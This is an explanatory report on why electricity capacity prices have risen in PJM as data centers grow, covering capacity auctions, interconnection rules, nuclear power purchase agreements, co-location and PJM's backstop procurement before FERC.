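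Even a developer who could build in time might not rely on the auction price, because PJM sets it for only one year and a gas plant runs for decades. Suppose a plant needs an average of $400 per megawatt-day over 20 years, and its owner expects only $250 in each year after the first. Ignoring interest, the first-year price would have to be $3,250. This is why Brattle's estimates are much higher, from $633 to $3,040, for investors who expect today's high costs and prices to be temporary.

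If data centers don't open as planned, or if rival companies build too many plants, the shortage ends and the price drops. Most developers in PJM carry this risk themselves. Among plants that sold capacity in the three auctions before the latest one but hadn't started running, 96 percent of the capacity depended on market revenue, according to Lahvis and colleagues. A utility that can recover a plant's cost through regulated rates passes most of the risk to its customers, and a developer with a long-term contract passes it to the buyer.

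PJM also keeps changing its rules. In recent years it has revised the minimum price that some plants may offer, the limits on other offers and the way it rates each plant's capacity. It calls the larger problem a "credibility trap," in which a price high enough to pay for new plants makes bills so high that politicians step in to lower the price, so investors don't expect it to last.

PJM argues that its price collar discourages construction and encourages owners to sell capacity to neighboring regions where prices are higher. The measured effect so far is small. In the 2027/28 auction, owners offered 810 megawatts at prices above the collar's ceiling, about an eighth of that year's shortfall, and PJM's simulation for 2028/29 found almost no extra supply without the collar. But neither figure includes plants that developers did not plan because of the ceiling.

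The collar's direct effect on new gas plants is probably also small, because it ends in May 2030 and few plants that companies start planning now could open by then. The indirect effect may be larger, because FERC has already extended the collar once and a developer planning a plant for 2032 has to consider that it may be extended again.

A higher ceiling would also be an expensive way to get new plants, because every existing plant would receive the higher price too. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that new supply would receive only 7 percent of the $163 billion that PJM's customers are projected to pay for capacity through 2033.

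### When a new plant hurts its owner

Companies that already own power plants have another reason not to build. Suppose a company owns 10,000 megawatts of plants and the market price is $50 per megawatt-hour. A new 1,000-megawatt plant would cost $40 per megawatt-hour to build and run, and would lower the market price by $2. A newcomer that built it would sell at $48 and make $8,000 an hour. The existing company would make the same $8,000 on the new plant but lose $20,000 an hour on the plants it already has.

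Using a model developed at Princeton University, Crosier and colleagues study how this affects construction as data centers arrive. They start with figures based on the Texas grid: a wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour, 55 gigawatts of ordinary demand and 8 gigawatts from data centers. Ordinary demand grows by 3 percent a year. Data centers open at random times and add an average of 6 gigawatts a year. The price adjusts until demand equals what the plants can supply.

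One owner holds all the plants in the model and decides how much effort to put into building more. More effort makes it likelier that the next plant opens soon, but each increase in effort costs more than the last. The owner chooses the effort that gives the highest revenue over six years, after subtracting the cost of building. The solution is a simple rule:

*effort = value of all plants with one more − value of all plants without it − a fixed threshold*

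An owner of many power plants earns money from a new plant's sales but loses money on its existing plants, because the added supply lowers the price they receive. If the loss is larger than the gain, the owner doesn't build. With the paper's starting numbers, another gigawatt lowers the price by about $0.66 per megawatt-hour. The owner would earn about $29,000 an hour from the new plant and lose about $42,000 an hour on its other 63 gigawatts. Building becomes profitable once data centers have pushed up the price, and stops being profitable when enough new plants have opened, even if demand is still growing.

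In this model the price rises from $30 to between $46 and $49 over six years, even though the owner invests optimally. Under the paper's equations, the price would reach about $50 if nobody built anything, so the owner's investment makes little difference. When Crosier and colleagues instead assume that plants open at roughly the pace of the past decade, the average price after six years is only about $33.

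That comparison suggests the model exaggerates how much owners hold back. Real markets have many owners, and Crosier and colleagues leave competition between them to future work. A lower price hurts a newcomer with no existing plants only through its new plant. The model also ignores any revenue after six years, which makes new plants look less valuable than they are. On the other hand, it assumes that ordinary customers stop using power altogether if the average price reaches $70. Real households wouldn't do that, so the assumption holds the modeled price down.

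Where a few companies own much of the supply, as in PJM, it is still plausible that they hold back new plants to keep prices high. But this can't explain the latest capacity auctions, because the price was stuck at the ceiling. Owners could have added roughly 8,500 megawatts in the 2028/29 auction before the price fell below the $325 ceiling, so a large company would have lost no capacity revenue in that auction by building within that amount. It would still have had to consider the effect on energy prices and on capacity prices in later years.

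### Why Texas adds plants faster

Texas added about 43 gigawatts of generation between 2020 and 2024, while PJM, whose grid is about twice as big, added 18. These figures come from *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*, a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee fact sheet for a bill that would spread the Texas method to other regions. The fact sheet also reports that projects in Texas connect about two years faster than projects elsewhere in the country.

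The method, known in the industry as "connect and manage", requires less study before a plant can connect. Texas lets a new plant connect quickly and cuts its output when the lines are full, so the owner bears the risk of lost sales. PJM usually checks in advance that the grid can deliver the plant's output when demand is highest, and the developer may have to pay for grid upgrades far from the plant. Federal rules offer a lighter form of connection outside Texas, but many grid operators require nearly as much study for it, according to the fact sheet. pv magazine USA's *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to connect and manage* (2026) also credits the method for the state's lead.

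Part of the difference comes from how the two markets work. PJM buys capacity, so it has a reason to check that each plant's power can be delivered at peak demand. Texas doesn't buy capacity, so it can connect a plant without promising that all its output will be usable when the grid is most strained. Texas also has plenty of open land with strong wind and sun, which New Jersey would still lack if connection rules changed.

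Gas plants remain expensive even when they can connect to the grid quickly. Lenders won't finance an efficient new gas plant in Texas without a contract of about $70 per megawatt-hour, according to Foley in *The Queue Before the Queue*. That is more than twice the state's average wholesale price, although gas plants sell mostly in hours when the price is above average. Solar farms and batteries benefit more from quick connections because their developers don't have to wait for a turbine.

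According to a briefing by Orrerie, EIA projected that companies would add a record 86 gigawatts of capacity nationwide in 2026, 93 percent of it solar, batteries and wind. That leaves about 6 gigawatts for gas and everything else. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* counts 95 gigawatts under construction that could open in 2026, nearly double what opened in 2025.

About 2.1 gigawatts of new capacity opened in PJM's region in 2025, most of it solar, according to Charles River Associates. That is roughly 4 percent of the national total, though the region has about a fifth of the country's people. PJM gives solar farms a low capacity rating because they produce little or nothing on dark winter mornings, when much of its shortage risk occurs.

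The record may not last. In July 2025, Congress moved up the end of federal tax credits for wind and solar, which gives developers a reason to finish projects early. Stand-alone solar capacity in the queue fell 22 percent in the year to June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Gas capacity in the queue rose from 247 to 305 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, by Interconnection.fyi's count. Developers are therefore moving from solar plants, which they can build quickly, to gas plants, which need turbines.

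Other regions have tried to speed up connections, with mixed results. California's queue fell by half in three years, to 182 gigawatts, as new rules pushed out weaker projects, according to S&P Global (2026). The grid operators in California and Texas each signed agreements for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025. The southern Plains operator ran a one-time fast track that has mostly helped plants that burn fuel, according to Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*.

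### Options that take less time

Companies can add some capacity without building a new plant. The table gives the amounts in PJM so far. All are in unforced capacity, except those for the fast-track round and delayed closures.

| Option | Amount in PJM | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to existing plants | 208 MW in the 2028/29 auction, and much of the 7,897 MW in a fast-track round | Few suitable sites |
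| Delayed closures | 1,100 MW for 2026/27 | Old plants close eventually |
| Batteries, including those paired with solar | 478 MW for 2028/29, up from 205 MW the year before | They run for only a few hours |
| Customers paid to cut their use | 7,017 MW for 2028/29, down from 7,299 MW | Participation has been falling |

Upgrades to existing plants, such as more efficient turbines, avoid much of the permitting and often use the grid connection already in place. PJM gave them priority in its fast-track round, which let 41 projects move ahead of others. If all 7,897 megawatts open and count at the average rate of 78 percent, they will provide about 6,200 megawatts of unforced capacity. That is nearly enough to fill the 2028/29 gap of 6,831 megawatts, but the projects will open gradually through 2031.

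By then demand will have grown. PJM expects its summer peak to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts in 2030. Meeting that growth at the current reserve requirement would take another 25 gigawatts of unforced capacity.

Batteries are growing fastest, from 14 megawatts in the 2025/26 auction to 478 in the latest one. Developers have another 6,416 megawatts of stand-alone batteries in PJM's second group of connection studies. Brattle's *Outlook for Energy Storage in PJM* (2025) forecasts that batteries will play an important part in serving large new customers through 2032. Batteries help most in a shortage that lasts a few hours. During a cold spell of several days, PJM also needs plants that can recharge them.

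Flexible demand could matter more than any of these if data centers took part. If 10 gigawatts of data centers cut their use by 15 percent at the peak, PJM's capacity requirement would fall by about 1,400 megawatts. The whole 2028/29 gap would close if about 7,300 megawatts of data centers could shut down completely during a shortage. PJM's board proposed a similar measure in July. From June 2027, new large customers that haven't brought their own new supply would have their power cut before PJM turned to its usual emergency measures.

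PJM's board decided in January 2026 to offer a faster connection track to large customers that bring new generation, according to Advanced Energy United, a trade group. The faster track shortens only the study stage, so it mainly helps batteries, upgrades and developers who already have a turbine on order. The United States Energy Association's *Cost of Permitting Delays* (2026) warns that when delays determine what gets built, investment shifts to whatever is quickest and away from plants that can run at any time.

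### What slow construction does to prices

A supply curve gives the amount of power that companies will provide at each price. Over a year or two the curve is steep, because companies can only run the plants they have, and the last ones they turn on are expensive to run. Over a decade it is much flatter, because companies build more plants when the price of power is above the cost of supplying it from a new plant.

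Suppose a region uses 50 gigawatts at $50 per megawatt-hour, and data centers add 4 gigawatts of demand a year for five years. Each added gigawatt that new plants don't supply raises the price by $2, and a new plant breaks even at $60. The table compares a region where plants open as soon as they would break even with one where they open four years late.

| Year | Demand added so far (GW) | Price if plants open at once ($ per MWh) | Price if plants open four years late ($ per MWh) |
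|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 12 | 60 | 74 |
| 5 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| 7 | 20 | 60 | 76 |
| 9 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

Both regions end up with the same plants and the same price. But in year 5, the delay costs existing customers an extra $30 per megawatt-hour, or about $13 billion that year.

A temporary price peak, however high, also gives developers little reason to build, because they have to plan for the price when the plant opens. A company that starts a plant in year 5, when the price is $90, opens it in year 9 and sells at $60.

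The price doesn't return to $50 either, because new plants cost more than old ones. If companies need to build gas plants, the large rise in the cost of those plants since 2020 has raised the flat part of the curve too. Faster permits and connections would shorten the peak, but they wouldn't return the price to $50 unless they also made plants cheaper.

Demand could also fall after the plants open. If half of the data centers closed in year 9, the region would have 5 gigawatts more capacity than it needed and the price would drop to $40. The owners of the new plants need $60 to recover their costs, so they would lose money unless a buyer had already agreed to pay at least that much.

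## How power purchase agreements change the supply left for others

In a power purchase agreement (PPA), a buyer commits to pay for a generator's output on agreed terms, often for 15 or 20 years. Technology companies use these contracts to secure power for data centers and to support their claims to run on clean energy. Whether other customers gain or lose depends mainly on what would have happened to the plant without the contract.

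### Physical and financial agreements

In a physical agreement, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity at an agreed point on the grid and uses or resells it. In June 2026, Constellation, the largest U.S. nuclear operator, announced that it would sell Walmart about 176 megawatts from its Dresden plant in Illinois (Constellation, 2026). The sale covers energy, capacity and the right to claim the power as emissions-free.

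A financial agreement moves money but no electricity. The plant's owner sells power in the wholesale market, the buyer keeps its usual supplier, and the two settle the difference between a fixed price and the market price:

*payment from buyer to generator = (fixed price − market price) × output*

Suppose the fixed price is $50 per megawatt-hour. When the market price is $40, the buyer pays the generator $10. When it is $65, the generator pays the buyer $15. The generator ends up with $50 either way. The buyer's power costs rise and fall with the market, so the payments roughly cancel those changes if prices near the plant and the data center move together. If the power line between them is at capacity, the price might be $65 at the data center and $40 at the plant. The buyer then pays $65 for its power and another $10 to the generator.

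The plant feeds the same grid under both types of contract, so the difference matters less to other customers than to the buyer. Companies' descriptions of their contracts can be ambiguous. Constellation calls its agreement with Meta a contract for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, but *Constellation and Meta PPA*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes it as a purchase of Clinton's clean-energy attributes, not of electricity to run data centers.

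A developer wants a contract because it makes the plant cheaper to finance. For example, a 1,000-megawatt gas plant might cost $3 billion and run 60 percent of the time. Without a contract, lenders might put up 40 percent of the money at 8 percent interest, and investors might want a 15 percent return on the rest, for an average financing cost of 12.2 percent a year. With a 20-year contract, lenders might put up 70 percent at 6.5 percent and investors might accept 11 percent, for an average of about 7.9 percent. At these illustrative but plausible rates, the contract saves $130 million a year, or about $25 per megawatt-hour sold. The saving depends on the buyer's credit, because lenders and investors are relying on the buyer to keep paying for 20 years.

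Owners of existing plants also want contracts. A reactor costs about the same to run whatever its power sells for, so a few years of low prices can force it to close.

### Four plants a data center could sign with

The region in the earlier examples uses 50 gigawatts on average and pays a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Each gigawatt of demand without matching supply raises the price by $2, and each gigawatt of extra supply lowers it by $2. A 1,000-megawatt data center opens there and runs at full power all the time. The table compares contracts with four different plants, each producing a steady 1,000 megawatts.

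| The data center signs with | Price if the data center never opens ($ per MWh) | Price if it opens without the contract | Price if it opens with the contract | Supply left for others, compared with no data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing plant that would have run anyway | 50 | 52 | 52 | 1,000 MW less |
| An existing plant that would otherwise close | 52 | 54 | 52 | No change |
| A new plant that nobody would otherwise build | 50 | 52 | 50 | No change |
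| A new plant that another buyer would have signed for | 48 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 MW less |

A $2 difference costs the region's existing customers about $876 million a year. The contract saves them that much if it keeps a plant open or pays for one that nobody would otherwise build.

A power purchase agreement with a plant that would have run anyway doesn't itself change the price of electricity. If a data center uses 1,000 megawatts that used to serve other customers, those customers have to turn to costlier plants, but this pressure on prices comes from the added demand. The same thing would happen if the data center bought its power in the market, and canceling the contract wouldn't free any power for others unless the data center also used less.

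The contract still determines who avoids the higher price. If it fixes the price at $50, the data center saves $2 per megawatt-hour, or $17.5 million a year, and the plant's owner earns that much less. Other customers pay $52 either way. If a local utility used to buy the plant's output at a fixed $50 and lost it to the data center when the utility's contract ended, its customers now pay $52 too.

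A fixed-price contract saves its buyer more when a shortage raises market prices. Suppose a city-owned utility planned to buy a new plant's output at $50 per megawatt-hour, but a data center signed first, and the market price later reaches $70. The utility's customers pay $175 million a year more than they would have under the contract, and the data center avoids that cost. The average price across the region is the same whichever buyer signs.

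It is often hard to tell which row a contract belongs in. If developers can easily build another plant, the city utility signs with that one instead, and the data center's contract has added supply. If turbines and grid connections are scarce, the utility may have no other plant to sign with. An owner's threat to close a plant is also hard to judge, because data centers push up prices, which may keep the plant open without a contract.

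The cost to other customers also depends on when the new plant opens. If the data center opens in 2027 and its plant in 2032, the data center relies on existing supply for five years. At $876 million a year, that costs other customers about $4.4 billion.

A contract can also cover a data center's energy without covering its capacity. The data center in the example uses 8.76 TWh a year. Solar farms that average a quarter of their maximum output would need 4,000 megawatts of panels to generate that much. If PJM counted 10 percent of those 4,000 megawatts as unforced capacity, the panels would provide 400 megawatts toward PJM's capacity requirement, while the data center would add about 940 megawatts to it.

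### Competing for contracts, turbines and connections

Technology companies can pay far more for electricity than most other buyers, and long contracts, turbines and grid connections are scarce. A 1,000-megawatt data center with $40 billion of buildings and computers might use 7 TWh a year. Paying an extra $20 per megawatt-hour to get power sooner would cost its owner $140 million a year, about a third of 1 percent of the investment. For a city-owned utility that sells 7 TWh at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same premium would raise its price by 20 percent.

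Retail suppliers, which sell power to households in restructured states, are also at a disadvantage because their customers can often leave within a year. A supplier that signs a 20-year contract at $60 and then sees the market fall to $45 will lose customers to rivals and still owe the $60. Suppliers therefore buy for a few years at a time, while reactor owners usually prefer 20 years of certain income from a company with an excellent credit rating.

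Buyers also compete for equipment. GE Vernova's existing gas turbine contracts would fill its factories until about the end of 2030, so a utility that wants to replace an old coal plant may have to wait behind data center developers who reserved turbines earlier. Developers backed by technology companies can also more easily afford the deposits that PJM requires at each stage of the connection process. On this view, a contract labeled as new supply often only changes which buyer gets a plant.

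Funding doesn't guarantee a project a place in the queue, though. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, a law firm's digest of federal orders, reports that PJM removed a 750-megawatt project by the reactor company Oklo from its latest study round because of gaps in the application. FERC upheld the decision in September 2026.

The crowding-out argument is difficult to test with prices because companies rarely disclose what they pay for nuclear power. Published price indices for PPAs mostly track developers' offers for wind and solar power. Those offers also reflect equipment costs and expiring tax credits, so a rising index wouldn't show that data centers had outbid other buyers. Constellation's share price rose 12.2 percent on October 6, the day the company announced its agreements with Google, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter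 (Gayed, 2026). The rise suggests that investors thought Google was paying more than the power would otherwise have earned, although part of it may reflect the planned expansion of the plants.

### What the nuclear agreements have added

Defenders reply that the contracts pay for plants, restarts and upgrades that the market wouldn't have financed. Large nuclear agreements are a useful test of this claim because the companies usually disclose how much of the capacity is new.

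| Plant | Buyer | Length | Existing supply (MW) | Added supply (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Amazon | Through 2042 | 1,920 | 0 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | Microsoft | 20 years | 0 | 835 |
| Clinton, Illinois | Meta | 20 years from June 2027 | 1,091 | 30 |
| Dresden, Illinois | Walmart | Two 15-year terms | 146 | 30 |
| Other Constellation contracts, second quarter of 2026 | Unnamed | 15 to 20 years | 744 | 0 |
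| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | Amazon | 20 years | Not counted | 190 |
| Constellation plants in PJM | Google | 20 years (added) and 15 years (existing) | 2,700 | 890 |

Together these contracts cover about 8,600 megawatts. About 2,000 of those, or 23 percent, are output that the grid didn't have before, including the restarted reactor's. The share is lower if Amazon is also buying existing output at Calvert Cliffs.

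The Crane plant is the best evidence for defenders of power purchase agreements. It is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and nobody had planned to reopen it before Microsoft signed a contract for its power. Utility Dive reported an expected restart in 2028. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, now expects it in the second half of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). A new gas plant ordered today would take much longer to start operating.

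Reactor upgrades, or uprates, also look like supply that the market would have been slow to build. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) describes a 20-year agreement that supports work on 11 reactors. Gayed puts Constellation's investment at more than $4.3 billion, or about $4.8 million per megawatt. If the owner has to recover 12 percent of that each year, as in the earlier example of a grid upgrade, each megawatt must earn about $580,000 a year. Under the current price ceiling, PJM's capacity auction pays at most $119,000 of that. The rest comes to about $57 for each megawatt-hour sold, before fuel and tax credits, which is more than PJM's average energy price in most recent years. Google's contract gives the owner a fixed income, so it doesn't have to rely on prices rising.

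On October 27, the Energy Department offered Constellation another source of money besides Google's contract, a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for nuclear expansion, according to Constellation's *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future*. If some of these uprates would have gone ahead with cheap federal loans alone, less of the added capacity is due to the contract.

Amazon's agreement at Calvert Cliffs includes $3 billion of investment and a longer life for the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). The Google and Amazon agreements, signed within a week of each other, support almost 1,100 megawatts of expansion, according to Walton's *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (2026). That is about twice the 525 megawatts of new and expanded capacity in PJM's latest auction. The comparison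 favors the contracts because the auction counted only plants that could be ready by June 2028, while the first of Google's uprates should open by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032.

Clinton is harder to classify. Its owner planned to close the plant until Illinois agreed to subsidize it, according to Power Technology. Customers in the state pay for those subsidies, which run until mid-2027, when Meta's contract takes over. Utility Dive reports that, according to Dominguez, the news about Three Mile Island led Meta to ask why that plant had been allowed to close. Meta then concluded that helping existing plants stay open and expand was as useful as finding new sources of power. But Clinton's prospects have since improved. Wholesale power prices have risen, and a federal tax credit supports existing reactors through 2032 if prices fall. Clinton would probably have kept running into the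 2030s without Meta, though perhaps not for another 20 years. If Illinois would otherwise have extended the subsidy, the contract also saves the state's customers that money.

Most of the contracted supply comes from plants that were already running and would most likely have kept running. Of the 920 megawatts that Constellation sold under long contracts in the second quarter of 2026, about 890 came from existing output. Google is buying 2,700 megawatts of existing supply, three for every megawatt it adds. This doesn't necessarily leave 2,700 megawatts less for other customers, since some of the contract may cover data centers that Google already runs. For those data centers, the contract changes who bears the risk of future prices but adds no demand.

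Dominguez defends the use of existing plants by arguing that the data economy can't grow if companies have "to wait for new power plants to be built" before connecting a data center. That is a good argument for connecting data centers sooner, but it implies that the critics' main point about supply is right. If data centers use existing plants while new ones are under construction, other customers compete for the remaining supply.

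The added supply is also small compared with the expected growth in demand. About 1,950 megawatts of it is in PJM, where summer peak demand is expected to grow by 27,000 megawatts between 2026 and 2030. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* argues that the country will have to build and restart reactors as well as upgrade existing ones.

Data centers' power purchase agreements have added supply that PJM's auctions didn't attract, but they have also put a larger amount of existing supply out of reach of buyers who want long-term fixed prices. The agreements can't explain much of the rise in capacity prices so far, because those prices depend on total supply and demand, and most of the contracted reactors would have been part of that supply anyway.

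### Data centers next to power plants

Co-location means placing a data center at a power plant so that it draws power directly from the plant. Developers like it because the connection can be faster and because a data center that takes little power from the grid may avoid most transmission charges.

Susquehanna became the test case for data centers drawing power directly from a plant. Amazon bought a data center site beside the plant from Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, in 2024. The companies asked FERC to let the site draw 480 megawatts directly from the plant instead of 300, and FERC refused that November. In 2025 the companies changed the arrangement to the 1,920-megawatt contract in the table, under which the power goes through the grid.

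PJM's market monitor objected to the original plan, warning that if other owners copied it, PJM would lose a large part of its cheapest steady supply, and energy and capacity prices would rise for everyone else. The grid, which utilities built partly to carry power from those reactors, would also have to carry replacement power from elsewhere.

The warning about prices is right, but it applies almost equally to a data center with an ordinary grid connection. If PJM counted 95 percent of a 1,000-megawatt reactor's capacity, the region loses 950 megawatts of unforced capacity when the reactor leaves the market to serve a data center. If the data center connects to the grid instead, PJM's requirement rises by about 940 megawatts, so the gap left for others is practically the same.

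Co-location can greatly reduce a data center's transmission charges. Suppose a utility charges $60,000 a year for each megawatt of peak demand. A 1,000-megawatt data center with an ordinary connection pays $60 million. If it takes 900 megawatts directly from the plant and reserves only 100 megawatts on the grid, it pays $6 million. Other customers are no worse off than before if the grid can plan for only 100 megawatts. But a reactor shuts down for refueling, and sometimes without warning. If the data center then draws 1,000 megawatts from the grid, the utility needs lines that can carry all of it, and other customers are paying for the data center's backup.

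In December 2025, FERC told PJM to write rules for co-located data centers. The companies that supply them must choose from several types of transmission service, according to the commission's announcement, reproduced in Certrec's *FERC Directs Nation’s Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules*. One type lets a data center draw power before the grid upgrades it needs are finished, as long as PJM can cut it off. Another lets it reserve a fixed amount of service and pay only for that, and a third provides whatever capacity the grid has to spare.

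FERC revisited the rules in June 2026 and accepted part of PJM's plan for carrying them out, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). PJM had proposed a size limit for customers who subtract on-site generation from their demand, and FERC told it to base the limit on the customer's demand instead of the generator's size. Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with the order but worried that data centers taking little or no transmission service could shift costs to other customers.

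### Gas plants built on site

A data center owner can also build a gas plant on site and use the grid only for backup, or not at all. In the four-plant table, this looks like a new plant that nobody would otherwise build, since the site adds a gigawatt of supply along with a gigawatt of demand. The wholesale price stays the same, and PJM doesn't need more capacity if the data center never draws on the grid.

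On-site plants affect other customers through the equipment and fuel they use. An isolated on-site plant has no other plants to back it up when a turbine breaks down, so its owner has to install more spare equipment than a grid operator needs for the same demand. PJM requires about 20 percent more installed capacity than its forecast peak, while an isolated 1,000-megawatt site might need 1,400 megawatts of turbines and engines. If that equipment comes from the same factories that supply utilities, the on-site plant uses more of their manufacturing capacity than a grid plant serving the same demand would.

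Many on-site plants use smaller turbines and engines, which manufacturers build on different production lines from the large turbines that utilities order. This reduces competition with utilities but doesn't remove it, because both need transformers, switchgear and skilled crews.

Developers have announced more than 23 gigawatts of on-site gas generation for data centers. If all of it ran at 80 percent of capacity and burned 9 million British thermal units per megawatt-hour, it would use nearly 4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 3 to 4 percent of US production. Efficient grid plants supplying the same data centers would use about 3 billion. Most of the extra gas demand therefore comes from the data centers' electricity use rather than from generating on site.

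A data center that generates its own power and never buys from the utility also pays nothing toward the existing wires, so it does not reduce other customers' share of that cost.

### Rules that make data centers bring supply

If added demand is raising prices, regulators could require new data centers to bring their own supply or to shut down when the grid runs short. PJM tried to do both, and its board's plan went to FERC on August 13 (Patel 2026, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*). Under the board's July proposal, PJM would have left new customers of 50 megawatts or more out of the capacity auction if they lacked their own new supply, and would have cut their power before other customers'.

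FERC rejected PJM's plan on October 9, keeping only the definition of a large customer and a registry of those customers. According to Gayed, the commission objected that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". States regulate retail service, and PJM's rules cover only the wholesale market. Troutman Energy Report says FERC also found that PJM had not shown other parts of the plan to be fair and free of undue discrimination. PJM may propose a different design.

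Excluding data centers from the 2028/29 auction would have improved reliability before it lowered prices. Supply was so short that the price would have stayed at its $325 ceiling until PJM removed about 9,000 megawatts of peak demand. Up to that point, excluding data centers would have closed the gap between supply and the requirement without lowering anyone's bill.

States can impose rules on large customers that FERC says PJM can't. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets the state's grid operator order new large customers to cut their electricity use in an emergency. In Indiana, the utility NIPSCO uses a separate company to supply data centers, and FERC approved NIPSCO's power contracts with that company on November 19. The arrangement is meant to keep the cost of the new supply out of other customers' rates.

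The federal government also favors making data centers pay, but it gives them more choice about how. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) said large customers should be able to "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need. Buying is the weakest of the three options because a data center can meet the condition by buying capacity from an existing plant, which adds none to the grid.

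### PJM's backstop procurement

PJM's other response to the shortage is to buy new capacity itself. In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states called for an emergency power auction. PJM designed a one-time purchase, called the backstop procurement, to fill the 6,831-megawatt gap left by the 2028/29 auction. It planned to announce the winners by December 2, 2026, but FERC suspended the plan in September.

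PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) describes the plan's two parts. One is private matching, which runs for six to nine months. In June, PJM invited large customers and developers of new plants to volunteer, and the consultancy Charles River Associates pairs them up to negotiate their own contracts. Every megawatt of qualifying new supply they sign for reduces the amount PJM has to buy.

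The other part is a central purchase, which works like a financial PPA for capacity. Developers offer new plants, expansions or customers willing to cut their use, and all of these must be ready by June 2032. PJM ranks the offers by how early they can start, then by price. The contracts run through May 2043, or up to 15 years, and each winner receives its own offer price instead of a common one. The average price can't exceed $555 per megawatt-day, but individual offers can.

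Suppose a developer wins at $500 and the regular auction clears at $325. The plant earns $325 in the auction and another $175 from buyers through the backstop charge. If the auction price rises to $600, the plant's owner pays back $100. The owner has to offer the capacity at a price of zero in every regular auction, so the new plants will hold down the regular price once the shortage eases. That helps customers but gives developers less reason to build without a backstop contract.

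Paying a high price only to new plants costs much less than paying it to every supplier. Filling the whole gap at $555 would cost about $1.4 billion a year, about $570 million more than at the regular price, if that stayed at $325. Removing the price ceiling would have cost $13.3 billion for 2028/29.

Under the plan, some developers will still find it cheaper to abandon a plant if construction costs jump. A developer whose plant is late pays a penalty of 20 percent of its contract price, and PJM cancels the contract after three years. For a 500-megawatt plant at $500 per megawatt-day, the penalties over three years come to about $55 million, compared with perhaps $1.5 billion to build the plant. Customers would have paid nothing for an abandoned plant, but they would still be short of power.

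### Who pays for the backstop

PJM's original plan divided the cost among areas according to each area's expected growth in demand between 2026 and 2028, and kept those shares fixed for 15 years. The companies that supply customers in each area would pay the charge, and the local utility would say which customers the supply was for. If the utility didn't assign the cost to data centers, PJM would spread it over everyone in the area, including households.

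If the contracts averaged $555 per megawatt-day, an area responsible for 1,000 megawatts would owe about $84 million a year beyond the regular auction price. Spreading that charge over 60 TWh of sales would add 0.14 cents per kilowatt-hour. Charging it only to data centers that use 7 TWh would add 1.2 cents to their rate. PJM told FERC that the plan's success depended on states protecting their own customers from the cost (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). ElectronEconomics (2026), a newsletter that follows the case (docket ER26-3380), concluded that PJM had left the states to decide which customers pay.

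On September 29, FERC accepted the central design of PJM's plan, including the $555 limit, but suspended the plan for five months. It opened a review of how PJM divides the cost, how much collateral suppliers have to post, and what a utility owes if it leaves PJM. It also encouraged PJM to file a better version without waiting for the review. PJM postponed the purchase, which had been about to open, and FERC's chair criticized the "mess" there, according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026).

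PJM filed the new version on October 29. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) explains that PJM would now base each area's share on growth in large customers' demand that local utilities report as firm, measured from the actual summer 2026 peak to the 2028/29 forecast. Suppliers would post less collateral, and city-owned utilities and cooperatives could no longer opt out. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, and PJM would post the results on May 10. FERC normally has 60 days to act, which puts a decision in late December.

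PJM had wanted to settle the backstop before its regular auction for 2029/30, which it plans to hold in December 2026. Under the new schedule, the auction will come first, so plant owners will make their offers without knowing how much subsidized supply is coming.

The purchase may also be far smaller than planned. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their forecasts of large customers' demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At $555 per megawatt-day, that amount would cost about $130 million a year.

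The forecasts may have fallen partly because the backstop changed utilities' incentives. Under the regular auction, a utility that includes a doubtful project in its forecast spreads most of the cost across PJM. Under the backstop, a utility that reports more growth increases its own area's share of a 15-year bill, so it has a reason to report only projects it is sure of.

If the lower figure is right, most of the shortage that PJM reported in July came from data centers that won't be running in 2028/29. Customers will still pay $325 per megawatt-day for that year unless PJM changes the auction's results. Leaving out those data centers' demand would have nearly eliminated the shortage, but by the earlier calculation it would not have brought the price below the ceiling.
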